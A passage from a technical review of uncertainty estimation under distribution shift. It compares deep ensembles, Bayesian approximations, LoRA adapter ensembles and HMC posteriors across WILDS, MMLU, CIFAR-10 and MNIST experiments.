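$$-\ln\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m\right) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(-\ln p_m\right)$$

holds for every test case, shifted or not. But the traffic system outputs at most five weighted trajectories, not the full averaged distribution, so the inequality need not apply to its score. The same DIM ensemble did improve the distance between the true path and the closest predicted one, from 0.94 to 0.92 on the shifted drives. The inequality also affects how to read the sleep results. An ensemble's log loss is bound to beat its average member's, so only the size of that gain is informative, whereas nothing guarantees a gain in macro F1 or ECE.

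Ensembling helped most in ranking predictions by their likely error. Malinin and colleagues replaced predictions with the true answers, starting with the most uncertain, and measured the area under the resulting error curve. For temperature prediction on the combined familiar and shifted test data, this area was 2.32 for a single model and 1.34 for the ensemble. Replacing predictions in random order would give an area of half the mean squared error, or about 2.33 for the single model and 2.00 for the ensemble. By this measure, which large errors dominate, the single model's uncertainty was hardly better than random, while the ensemble's was clearly useful.

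On the precipitation task, disagreement between ensemble members, measured by mutual information, detected the shift much better than the confidence of their averaged prediction (AUROC 0.83 against 0.66), but confidence was slightly better for spotting errors. In the sleep study, total entropy and its epistemic part detected unfamiliar recordings about equally well for the deep ensembles (0.81 and 0.80 with U-Sleep, 0.81 and 0.83 with the CNN-GRU), so the advantage of disagreement seems to depend on the task. On the traffic data, neither single models nor ensembles distinguished new cities from Moscow (AUROC between 0.51 and 0.53 on the final test set). Malinin and colleagues suggest that other drivers' behavior is so uncertain everywhere that a change of city hardly shows in the uncertainty estimates.

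## Fine-tuned pretrained networks, where ensembles can stop helping

The ensemble members in the sleep study were trained from scratch, each starting from its own random weights. As Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidential Transformation Network*, training from scratch has become so expensive that researchers usually take a network that someone else has already trained on a large general collection (a pretrained network) and train it further on their own smaller dataset (fine-tuning).

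If there is only one suitable checkpoint (a saved set of pretrained weights), every ensemble member has to start from it. *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022) notes that when the checkpoint is BERT, a language model, the members can differ only through the random weights of the new final layer, the order of the training examples and dropout. It also notes that fine-tuned weights tend to stay close to the checkpoint, so an ensemble usually gains very little. Adding a lot of noise to the weights makes the members more diverse but also less accurate.

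In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) found that networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint end up in the same basin of the loss landscape. Ensembles of these networks improved when the members explored more of that basin. When the members left it, they lost the benefits of pretraining and the ensemble got worse. Networks trained from scratch don't face this trade-off.

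Networks in one basin can still make different predictions, though. Lion and Bachmann (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, built ensembles whose members all had to stay in one basin, and closed much of the gap in test accuracy to ordinary deep ensembles. So the shared checkpoint is a reason to expect less disagreement, but how much remains has to be measured. The Brier score formula from the 2019 comparison gives an expected gain of $0.8V$ for five members, where $V$ is the variance of the members' probabilities around their average. If a shared start cut $V$ from 0.10 to 0.01, the gain would fall from 0.08 to 0.008, and the ensemble would still need five training runs.

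### Six tasks from WILDS

Seligmann and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question in 2023, using six datasets from the WILDS collection.

| Dataset | What the network predicts | Shifted test data | Main score | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PovertyMap | Wealth of an area in Africa, from satellite images | Other countries | Correlation with measured wealth, in urban or rural areas, whichever is worse | ResNet-18 |
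| iWildCam | Which of 182 animal species a camera trap photographed | New camera locations | Macro F1 | ResNet-50 |
| FMoW | Which of 62 kinds of building or land use a satellite image shows | Different years | Accuracy in the worst of five world regions | DenseNet-121 |
| RxRx1 | Which of 1,139 genetic treatments a sample of cells received | New laboratory batches | Accuracy | ResNet-50 |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Comments that mention particular demographic groups | Accuracy for the worst group | DistilBERT |
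| Amazon | The star rating that goes with a product review | New reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | DistilBERT |

DistilBERT is a smaller version of BERT. Only the PovertyMap networks started from random weights. The other image networks started from a checkpoint trained on ImageNet, and the members of each ensemble initially differed only in their new final layer.

Seligmann and colleagues tested a single network, MC dropout, SWAG, last-layer Laplace, SNGP and four kinds of variational inference. They also built ensembles of four or five members for six of these methods. The variational methods were ordinary mean-field inference, IVON, Rank-1 and SVGD. Rank-1 uses a more compact distribution, while SVGD trains several networks together and pushes their weights apart. On the fine-tuning tasks, mean-field inference, IVON and Rank-1 learned a distribution only for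 the final classification layers.

Seligmann and colleagues used shifted validation data for tuning where WILDS supplies it, but never the test data. They therefore had slightly more information than someone facing a new shift. For the fine-tuning tasks, they trained a pool of five or six networks and formed each ensemble by leaving out a different one. The ensembles share most of their members, which makes their confidence intervals too narrow.

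### Image networks

The table gives each method's result on shifted images, followed by the result for an ensemble of that method. F1 and accuracy are in percent, and a negative signed ECE means overconfidence.

| Method | iWildCam: F1 | Signed ECE | FMoW: accuracy | Signed ECE | RxRx1: accuracy | Signed ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 28.0 → 31.2 | −0.140 → −0.015 | 31.0 → 34.2 | −0.526 → −0.271 | 8.3 → 12.2 | −0.262 → −0.061 |
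| MC dropout | 27.4 → 31.6 | −0.138 → −0.008 | 30.7 → 35.3 | −0.520 → −0.253 | 8.3 → 12.1 | −0.288 → −0.073 |
| SWAG | 30.2 → 33.7 | −0.117 → −0.033 | 30.8 → 33.8 | −0.500 → −0.270 | 8.6 → 12.6 | −0.301 → −0.078 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 27.0 → 30.4 | −0.052 → +0.046 | 21.2 → 30.1 | −0.590 → −0.123 | 1.0 | −0.099 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 28.2 → 31.2 | −0.093 → −0.012 | 30.6 → 33.9 | −0.448 → −0.233 | 3.8 | −0.045 |

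Ensembling raised accuracy and reduced overconfidence in every case, even though the ensemble members shared the same pretrained checkpoint. On iWildCam, it cut overconfidence from 14 percentage points for a single network to 1.5. In the worst region of FMoW, though, the deep ensemble was still overconfident by 27 points, so its predicted probabilities were unreliable there.

Replacing each ensemble member with a local distribution added little beyond this. The SWAG ensemble had the best F1 on iWildCam, but it was more overconfident than the plain deep ensemble, even though a single SWAG model is less overconfident than a single ordinary network. A method's rank as a single model often predicted its ensemble's rank poorly.

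Averaging tends to lower confidence and raise accuracy, which increases the signed ECE. This improves calibration only if the members are overconfident. The Laplace models on iWildCam were overconfident by 5 points, and their ensemble was underconfident by almost as much. Ensembling also produced underconfidence on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with networks that Seligmann and colleagues trained from scratch. At the strongest corruption, a single SWAG model was overconfident by only 1.2 points, while the SWAG ensemble was underconfident by 8.2 points. The ensemble was still more accurate (72.8% against 69.6%).

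Some single models did very badly on RxRx1. Mean-field variational inference was less than half as accurate as the single network, and neither narrower priors nor a smaller weight on the divergence term fixed this. Its low signed ECE does not make it useful at that accuracy. Laplace's accuracy rose from 1.0% to 6.1% when the number of samples per prediction rose from 10 to 100, so sampling noise explains much of its failure on this dataset. On FMoW, even 1,000 samples raised its accuracy only to about 24%. Daxberger and colleagues got better results with Laplace on WILDS, but they used different trained networks and a formula that needs no sampling.

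On PovertyMap, the differences in correlation were too small to matter (0.49 for the single network and 0.52 for the deep ensemble, both ±0.07 or more). Numerical predictions are well calibrated if, for example, their 80% intervals contain the true value 80% of the time. Across ten such levels, the single network's intervals contained the true value an average of 38 percentage points less often than they should have. The shortfall was 28 points for the ensemble and 21 for Rank-1, the smallest of any method.

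Most of the ensemble figures for familiar images in the iWildCam results are probably wrong, because they nearly repeat the figures for shifted images. On familiar images, the deep ensemble has a reported F1 of 30.8, compared with 46.0 for a single network. The comparison on shifted images doesn't depend on these figures.

### Comments and product reviews

The two text tasks gave a different result. The table again shows each method followed by its ensemble. The Amazon figures cover all the new reviewers.

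| Method | CivilComments, worst group: accuracy | Signed ECE | Amazon: accuracy | Signed ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 42.0 → 41.9 | −0.353 → −0.349 | 65.5 → 65.9 | −0.067 → −0.058 | 0.815 → 0.800 |
| MC dropout | 32.6 → 32.6 | −0.417 → −0.412 | 65.7 → 66.0 | −0.019 → −0.012 | 0.789 → 0.780 |
| SWAG | 44.8 → 42.9 | −0.184 → −0.183 | 63.9 → 64.6 | +0.031 → +0.040 | 0.840 → 0.828 |
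| Last-layer Laplace | 42.4 → 42.0 | −0.347 → −0.348 | 65.4 → 65.9 | −0.067 → −0.058 | 0.816 → 0.800 |
| IVON | 48.0 → 46.5 | −0.421 → −0.396 | 66.1 → 66.5 | −0.053 → −0.045 | 0.794 → 0.779 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 53.7 → 52.5 | −0.361 → −0.338 | 69.5 → 70.9 | −0.154 → −0.105 | 0.898 → 0.748 |

(Accuracy can be below 50% on a yes-or-no task because WILDS also separates the groups by label, so the worst group may contain only toxic comments.)

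Ensembling four or five training runs of the ordinary network barely helped. Its worst-group accuracy on CivilComments didn't change, and its overconfidence fell by less than half a point. Seligmann and colleagues conclude that ensembles have no benefit for fine-tuned pretrained networks. That is slightly too strong, because on Amazon, ensembling mean-field variational inference removed about a third of its overconfidence and gave the best log loss of any method.

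Apart from Rank-1, which did about equally well, mean-field variational inference was clearly the most accurate single-basin method. It seems to have been a better classifier in general rather than especially good at handling shift, because its lead over the single network was slightly larger on reviews from familiar reviewers (73.0% against 67.8% accuracy) than on reviews from new ones. The cause of this lead remains unclear. The type of distribution is unlikely to explain it, because IVON also learns an independent Gaussian for each weight and did much worse. Seligmann and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Weakening the single network's weight penalty on CivilComments improved its accuracy, but not enough to catch up, and restricting SWAG or dropout to the last layer on Amazon didn't help.

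SWAG had the smallest calibration error on the worst group of comments, but it was simply less confident about everything. The signed ECE and accuracy imply an average confidence of 63% on that group, compared with 77% for the single network. Over all comments, SWAG's confidence was about 73% and its accuracy 88%, while the single network's confidence was 93% and its accuracy 92%. SWAG therefore reduced overconfidence on the hardest comments but worsened calibration on most others.

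Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensembles fail largely because their members start close together, from a shared checkpoint, and so converge to the same basin. Shorter training doesn't seem to be the cause, because the networks went through 84,000 weight updates on CivilComments and 97,000 on iWildCam.

A shared checkpoint can't be the whole explanation, since the image networks also started from one and their ensembles worked. The size of the updates may also matter. The learning rate was 0.00001 for text and between 0.00003 and 0.0001 for the image tasks, so the image networks could have moved several times further from their checkpoint. They may also have needed larger updates, because pretraining on everyday photographs is poor preparation for microscope images of cells. Measuring disagreement between ensemble members at several learning rates would test whether update size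 matters.

The text result comes from two tasks and one small architecture, and Seligmann and colleagues say the failure may be limited to DistilBERT. They also caution that their findings apply only to fine-tuning, except for those on PovertyMap and CIFAR-10.

### Adapters for large language models

Large language models are usually too big to fine-tune in full, let alone several times. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the pretrained weights frozen and trains a small addition to some of the layers. If $W_0$ is a layer's frozen weight matrix, with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted layer uses

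$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ is $n \times r$, $A$ is $r \times d$, and the rank $r$ is small. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, $W_0$ has about 16.8 million weights. With $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ have 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many.

Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) observed in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning* that even five copies of a large model often don't fit in memory, but an ensemble of adapters is practical to store because many adapters can share one frozen model. They reported consistent gains in accuracy and uncertainty estimates. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) used the entropy of such ensembles to study how Mistral-7B adapts to different sets of multiple-choice questions.

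Adapters make the shared-checkpoint problem worse. $B$ usually starts at zero, so every adapter initially leaves the model unchanged. All the members therefore start with the same predictions, and most of their weights stay identical throughout training.

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, provide the broadest comparison so far. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen3 family, repeated each experiment with four random seeds, and averaged ten predictions for every method that samples. The methods include an ensemble of ten adapters, MC dropout, temperature scaling and four approximations designed for adapters:

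- Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to a trained adapter.
- BLoB is mean-field variational inference on $A$. It learns a mean and a standard deviation for each entry, and samples $W = W_0 + B(A_\mu + A_\sigma \odot \epsilon)$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise.
- ScalaBL puts a vector $s$ of only $r$ random numbers between the two matrices, so that $W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A$. In the example above, it learns 8 standard deviations for the layer instead of BLoB's 32,768.
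- TFB adds noise to an adapter that has already been trained. It searches for the largest amount of noise that changes the log loss on the training data by no more than about 0.3%.

The comparison doesn't include adapters trained with IVON.

### From science questions to other subjects

In one experiment, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned the models on OpenBookQA, a set of four-choice elementary science questions, and tested them on biology, computer science, chemistry, mathematics and physics questions from MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. The table averages their results over the five subjects.

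| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy: single adapter | Accuracy: ensemble | Log loss: single adapter | Ensemble | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | ScalaBL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 39.8% | 41.8% | 1.72 | 1.55 | 1.26 | 1.46 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 1.7 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.14 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| 4 billion | 65.3% | 65.2% | 1.60 | 1.30 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
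| 8 billion | 67.6% | 68.2% | 1.24 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 14 billion | 73.0% | 71.3% | 1.25 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.70 |

The accuracy result for DistilBERT mostly holds for these larger models. The ensemble was about two points more accurate than a single adapter at the smallest size and about two points less accurate at the largest, with little difference in between.

By contrast, the ensemble improved log loss at every size. The single adapters left a lot of room for improvement. Giving each of the four answers a probability of 0.25 would result in a log loss of 1.39. The 4-billion-parameter model did worse than this despite answering 65% of the questions correctly, so it must often have assigned extremely high probabilities to wrong answers.

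But temperature scaling, which needs one adapter and one pass per prediction, had a lower log loss than the ten-adapter ensemble at every model size. It probably did well because the single adapters were already overconfident on OpenBookQA, so the fitted temperature was high enough to help on other subjects too. Even after scaling, the 8-billion-parameter model was less well calibrated on those subjects, with an average ECE of 0.126 compared with 0.033 on OpenBookQA.

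The comparison did not include a temperature-scaled ensemble, so the table can't show whether averaging adapters helps once confidence has been corrected. ScalaBL and BLoB also beat the ensemble at most sizes, but had no consistent advantage over temperature scaling.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the ensemble. On another task, matching a plotted curve to its formula with no shift, the ensemble built on an 8-billion-parameter model had a log loss of 0.132, compared with 0.092 for the single adapter. Averaging the members' predictions can't give a higher log loss than the members' average, so the members must have been worse on average than the single adapter. Samplawski and colleagues trained the ten adapters in parallel, which may have left each one undertrained. An ensemble of ten adapters, each trained as well as the single one, might therefore have done better on the MMLU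 questions too.

A second group has repeated part of the comparison on data without shift. *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports these log losses for the 4-billion-parameter model on OpenBookQA: 0.617 for a single adapter, 0.459 for an ensemble, 0.299 for BLoB and 0.293 for temperature scaling. The methods rank in the same order as in the table for the model of that size. This evidence is only partly independent, because the second group used the same code for these methods.

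Dropout is a weak method for adapters. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, its log loss on the MMLU questions was within about 0.01 of the single adapter's. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) reports a similar failure with adapters fine-tuned on OpenBookQA. Dropout's ECE was 8.8% on familiar questions but about 34% on computer science, law and health questions. The paper's variational method reduced ECE on those three subjects to between 11% and 17%, with nearly the same accuracy on law and somewhat higher accuracy on the other two.

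*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (2025) compared variational adapters on the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2. BLoB was better calibrated than the paper's own method, BayesLoRA, but less accurate on almost all tasks.

### Circuits and noisy scans

Samplawski and colleagues consider OpenBookQA a poor test because the answers depend mostly on what a model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning adds little on such datasets. On ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, it raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. A model's performance on physics questions therefore reflects Qwen3 more than the adapter.

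They therefore designed a test in which fine-tuning matters more. The model has to work out whether a logic circuit outputs true or false. The same problem can be written as a diagram made of text characters or as a formula, so the experimenter can change the form of the input without changing the answer.

Going from diagrams to formulas was easy for the smallest model, but the reverse was not. After training on formulas, the single adapter was right on 84.8% of new formulas and 62.5% of diagrams. Calibration on the diagrams varied between methods:

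| Method | Accuracy on diagrams | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adapter | 62.5% | 0.126 | 0.621 |
| Temperature scaling | 62.5% | 0.123 | 0.622 |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.9% | 0.135 | 0.617 |
| MC dropout | 62.8% | 0.108 | 0.640 |
| BLoB | 63.2% | 0.079 | 0.637 |
| TFB | 60.2% | 0.033 | 0.666 |

The ensemble made no difference here, much as on the DistilBERT tasks. Temperature scaling didn't help either, presumably because the adapter was already well calibrated on formulas (with an ECE of 0.031). TFB had the lowest ECE but also the worst log loss in the table, close to the 0.693 that comes from always answering "50%". Adding noise made its probabilities less extreme but no more informative.

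In the third test, Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on yes-or-no questions about X-ray, CT and MRI scans, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the test scans. Accuracy fell sharply for every method. At the highest noise level, the single adapter still had low entropy when it was wrong, while BLoB, ScalaBL, TFB and Laplace-LoRA were much more uncertain about their errors. Temperature scaling was again competitive. This measurement covers only the errors, so it doesn't show whether the models were less uncertain when they were right.

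Samplawski and colleagues recommend collecting a validation set and using temperature scaling if the main goal is a calibrated classifier. They consider Bayesian adapters more useful when there is little training data. On a commonsense reasoning task without shift, these adapters had better uncertainty scores than a single adapter when the training set was small, but the difference disappeared as the set grew towards 10,000 examples.

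A single temperature can't adapt the correction to each input. Chun and colleagues instead train a small extra network that rescales the logits separately for each input and leaves the pretrained model unchanged. They report that this adds almost no computation at prediction time and gives better uncertainty estimates than other methods applied after training, for both image classifiers and language models, on familiar and unfamiliar data.

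## Why a closer match to the Bayesian posterior can do worse under shift

A more faithful approximation to the true posterior can give worse predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Tests on small networks using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) showed this, which surprised the researchers who ran them. Researchers usually treat MC dropout, SWAG and variational inference as substitutes for the true posterior that need less computation, which implies that a closer approximation should predict better.

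### Sampling the posterior of a ResNet-20

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a ResNet-20 with 40,960 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. They replaced batch normalization with a layer that treats each image separately, because batch normalization makes the training examples depend on one another. They also left out data augmentation (random alterations of the training images) because it would have made the posterior random. Every weight had an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1/5.

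Each sample required 70,248 small simulation steps, each a full pass through the training data. Three chains started from different random weights and produced 290 samples each. The researchers discarded the first 50 from each chain, leaving 720. The experiment took about 2,400 times as many passes as their deep ensemble of 50 networks. One sample took about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips, so the experiment would take about 12 days with the three chains running in parallel.

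The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and the average over 16 corruptions at five strengths.

| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Single network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 78.8% |

On ordinary images, HMC was more accurate than the large ensemble. On corrupted images, it was no more accurate than the single network and six points behind the ensemble. The worst case was the strongest pixelation, which leaves the pictures recognisable to a person, but HMC scored 44% and the single network 69%. SGLD, which samples the posterior only roughly, was the most accurate on corrupted images, where the ensemble usually leads.

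Shift mostly hurt HMC's accuracy and log loss. HMC was better calibrated than the single network on some corruptions and worse on others. It was slightly better than the ensemble at detecting inputs from unseen classes, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.853 for house numbers and 0.857 against 0.853 for CIFAR-100 images.

Without augmentation, these networks are weaker than usual. The single network reached only 83.4% accuracy on ordinary images, while Seligmann and colleagues report 92.5% for a single ResNet-20. The experiment's conditions therefore suit HMC, which makes HMC's poor result under corruption more striking. But the gap may differ in size for networks trained in the standard way.

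Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues suspected that individual posterior samples were the problem. Each sample fits the training data less well than a network trained by gradient descent. Averaging the samples' predictions more than makes up for this on ordinary images, but may not when noise makes every sample less accurate. They checked this with a small network on MNIST digits. Under heavy noise, the network trained by gradient descent was right almost 60% of the time, and a single HMC sample only about 20%. This showed that the individual samples were the weakness, but not why noise hurt them so much.

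### Weights that the training data never test

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found an explanation in the pixels that never change. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the image, so pixels near the border are 0 (black) in every training example. In a fully connected network, a hidden unit receives the input

$$z = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

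where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $b$ is a constant that the network also learns. If pixel $k$ is always 0 in training, the product $w_k x_k$ is always 0 too, and $w_k$ has no effect on how well the network fits the data. Let $w_{-k}$ stand for all the other weights. If the prior treats $w_k$ as independent of them, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w_{-k})\, p(w_{-k})\, p(w_k)$$

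The weight $w_k$ appears only in the last factor, which is its prior, so its posterior equals its prior however many digits the training set contains. A correctly working HMC sampler therefore draws this weight at random from its prior.

Ordinary training looks for the peak of the same posterior. In its loss, only the penalty on large weights depends on $w_k$, and that penalty is smallest at zero. Training therefore shrinks $w_k$ toward zero, and the single network ends up ignoring the pixel, even though the data contain no evidence that it should.

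Suppose that 100 such pixels switch on at test time, each with brightness 1, and that the prior has a standard deviation of 0.3. The 100 random weights add noise with a standard deviation of $0.3 \times \sqrt{100} = 3$ to the hidden unit. The single network gets no noise because its 100 weights are zero.

Noise of this size can switch the unit on or off. Many networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If the rest of the image contributes an input of 1, the unit should be on, but in 37% of the sampled networks the noise makes its total input negative and turns it off. If the rest of the image contributes −1, the noise turns on a unit that should be off, also in 37% of the sampled networks.

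Averaging over many samples doesn't remove the effect, because a ReLU unit sets negative inputs to zero and so the noise doesn't cancel. In a linear model, the noise would cancel in the average prediction and only widen the uncertainty around it. For the unit with an input of −1, the average output rises from 0 to about 0.76. Later layers then receive values that were rare in training.

### Pixels that always vary together

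Unused pixels would be easy to remove, but they are only the simplest case. If two neighbouring pixels are always equal in the training images, their joint contribution is $(w_1 + w_2)x_1$, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. The posterior therefore keeps the prior's full uncertainty about $w_1 - w_2$, whereas the penalty makes the two weights equal, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for any given $w_1 + w_2$.

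If noise changes the pixels from 1 and 1 to 1.5 and 0.5, the hidden unit's input changes by $(w_1 - w_2)/2$. This is zero for the single network and random for each posterior sample. (The invented linear model that illustrated the variational method of Wenger and colleagues has the same free direction, where the extra variance looked like an advantage.)

The general result covers any linear relationship that holds throughout the training set. Suppose every training input satisfies

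$$\sum_i c_i x_i = c_0$$

with the constants scaled so that their squares add up to one. If the first layer's weights and constants all have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$, the combination $\sum_i c_i w_i - c_0 b$ keeps its prior distribution, $\mathcal{N}(0, \alpha^2)$. Ordinary training sets it to zero. Any corruption that breaks the relationship then disturbs the Bayesian average but leaves the single network's response to that direction unchanged.

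Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues tested the mechanism directly. They ordered the directions in MNIST's pixel space by how much the training images vary along them. Along the directions with almost no variation, the HMC weights followed the prior and the single network's weights were close to zero. They then added noise to the test images along the 50 most variable or the 50 least variable directions. Noise along the most variable directions harmed both models about equally. The single network was very robust to noise along the least variable directions, but the Bayesian average was not. This is strong evidence because the theory predicts a difference only for the least variable directions.

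Convolutional networks apply each small filter to every part of an image, including the middle, so black borders need not cause trouble. The argument applies instead to the patches that a filter covers. If brightness changes smoothly in nearly all training patches, some combinations of neighbouring pixels hardly vary, and noise disturbs exactly those combinations. Moving a digit sideways leaves its patches almost unchanged. In the experiments, Bayesian convolutional networks did badly on noisy images but did well on shifted or rotated digits, as this account predicts.

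The amount of training data also matters. With only 50 training digits, many directions remain unconstrained, and HMC scored 53.4% on ordinary test digits, compared with 66.4% for a single network. With 1,000 digits, both scored about 90%.

The explanation is less certain for the ResNet-20's 25-point loss on pixelated images. The tests of individual directions used small networks on MNIST, and Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues expect the analysis to hold for deeper networks but have not checked this. The Bayesian average did better than the single network under a different shift, in which ten pixels revealed the correct digit in training but not at test time. A convolutional network scored 64.3% with HMC and 48.6% with ordinary training, while an ensemble of ten scored 73.0%.

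### Why ensembles and most approximations escape

Each member of a deep ensemble is a network trained in the ordinary way, so its unused weights are close to zero. The members therefore differ mostly in directions that affect the fit, where training can lead to different solutions.

SWAG builds its Gaussian from weights recorded late in training. By then the penalty has pushed the unused combinations towards zero, so the Gaussian has little variance along them. MC dropout removes units from an ordinarily trained network, which doesn't restore the missing random weights. Last-layer Laplace keeps the first layer at its trained values, which avoids the problem at the input.

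Mean-field variational inference avoids this problem only in some cases. An unused pixel has its own weight, and an independent Gaussian can match that weight's prior exactly, so the method has the same problem there. When two pixels are always equal, the data determine only the sum of their weights, but the best independent Gaussians are narrow in the difference too. The method avoids the problem in this case because it can't represent correlated weights, which is normally a defect. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix would match the posterior better, but it would lose this advantage because it could stay wide in the difference.

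The next table shows accuracy for a fully connected network on MNIST.

| Test digits | Single network | Mean-field variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Changed size | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Increased brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Added stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

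On noisy digits, variational inference falls between the other two, as the theory suggests. Its large lead over the single network on brighter and striped digits needs some other explanation.

Whether the single network avoids this problem depends on how it is trained. Without a penalty, an unused weight stays at its random starting value. Because standard starting values are small, unpenalised networks were still fairly robust in experiments by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues. When they started the weights at larger values, the networks became less robust to most corruptions.

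The scale of the prior may also explain why Wenger and colleagues' method did well on severely corrupted images, even though it deliberately keeps the prior's uncertainty in directions that the data don't constrain. The noise in the hidden unit is proportional to the prior's standard deviation, so a narrow prior on the first layer would do little harm.

### Changing the prior

One could defend the posterior by arguing that high uncertainty is correct given the prior and the data. The prior gave substantial probability to a large weight on an unused pixel, and the training data provided no evidence against it. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues reply that a good account of uncertainty shouldn't make a network highly uncertain about a slightly noisy but clearly recognisable digit. Both positions can hold if the problem is the prior rather than the averaging.

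A quick remedy is to use a cold posterior, which sharpens the whole posterior by raising it to the power $1/T$ with $T$ below 1. For an unused weight, this multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{T}$, so $T = 0.01$ would reduce the noise in the worked example from 3 to 0.3. In the MNIST experiments, cold posteriors helped against noise but worsened results for brightness and stripes, and they hardly changed the average over all corruptions. Priors with heavier tails than a Gaussian didn't solve the problem either.

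A more targeted remedy, the EmpCov prior, uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the training inputs to set the prior for the first layer:

$$p(w^{1}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha \Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The prior is wide in directions where the training inputs vary a lot, and its variance is only $\epsilon$ in directions where they never vary. With $\epsilon = 0.0001$, the 100 pixels from the example would add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. For convolutional layers, $\Sigma$ comes from image patches. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

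EmpCov helped considerably but unevenly. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, HMC with EmpCov was competitive with an ensemble of ten and was the only HMC variant to match the ensemble consistently on log loss and ECE. It still did worse than a single network when the corruption changed the contrast. On MNIST, EmpCov raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise but barely helped with brightness or fog.

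Brightness and fog corruptions raise the average pixel value. Adding a constant $c$ to every pixel changes a filter's output by $c$ times the sum of the filter's weights, which can turn a ReLU unit off across the whole image. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues therefore proposed a SumFilter prior, which favours filters whose weights sum to nearly zero. It greatly improved results on brightness and fog but not on Gaussian noise. They designed the prior after seeing HMC fail on these corruptions, so the improvement is better evidence for their diagnosis than for how the prior would perform on a new shift.

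Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, change the prior for nearly the opposite purpose, making it depend on both the training inputs and the new input. They fit the model with variational inference, use small resampled subsets of the training data to imitate possible shifts, and report substantially better uncertainty estimates. EmpCov makes a network less sensitive to what it has never encountered, while this adaptive prior makes its predictions less certain when the new input is far from the training data. A network should ignore a bright border if it is noise but not if it carries information about the answer, and training data in which the border is always black can't show which is the case.

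### Scoring methods by their distance from HMC

HMC samples can also serve as a yardstick for other methods. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues used two measures. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and HMC predict the same class. Total variation compares all the probabilities:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} \left|p_{\text{HMC}}(c \mid x_n) - p(c \mid x_n)\right|$$

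If two methods give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 in a two-class problem, their predictions are 0.2 apart. On corrupted images, the average distance from HMC's predictions was 0.245 for mean-field variational inference, 0.220 for the deep ensemble and 0.214 for SGLD. Three refinements of SGLD were closer, at 0.194 to 0.205, but all three were 0.6 to 5.4 points less accurate than plain SGLD under corruption. This fits the idea that matching the posterior more closely can reduce robustness, although four related samplers are not much evidence.

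In 2021, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked entrants to match HMC as closely as possible. According to the organisers' page, *NeurIPS BDL competition* (2021), the light track used CIFAR-10 and a prescribed network. The extended track added retina scans, other medical images and regression problems with a gap in the training data. Their report, *Evaluating Approximate Inference in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2022), records hundreds of submissions, and all the winning entries covered several modes of the posterior. This suggests that covering several modes matters for matching HMC, but the competition didn't reward accuracy or calibration as such. Seligmann and colleagues add that competition entries are usually tuned heavily to the task, so they reveal little about a method's general quality.

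Seligmann and colleagues compared their own ResNet-20 models with the published HMC samples. The table shows results at the third of five corruption levels.

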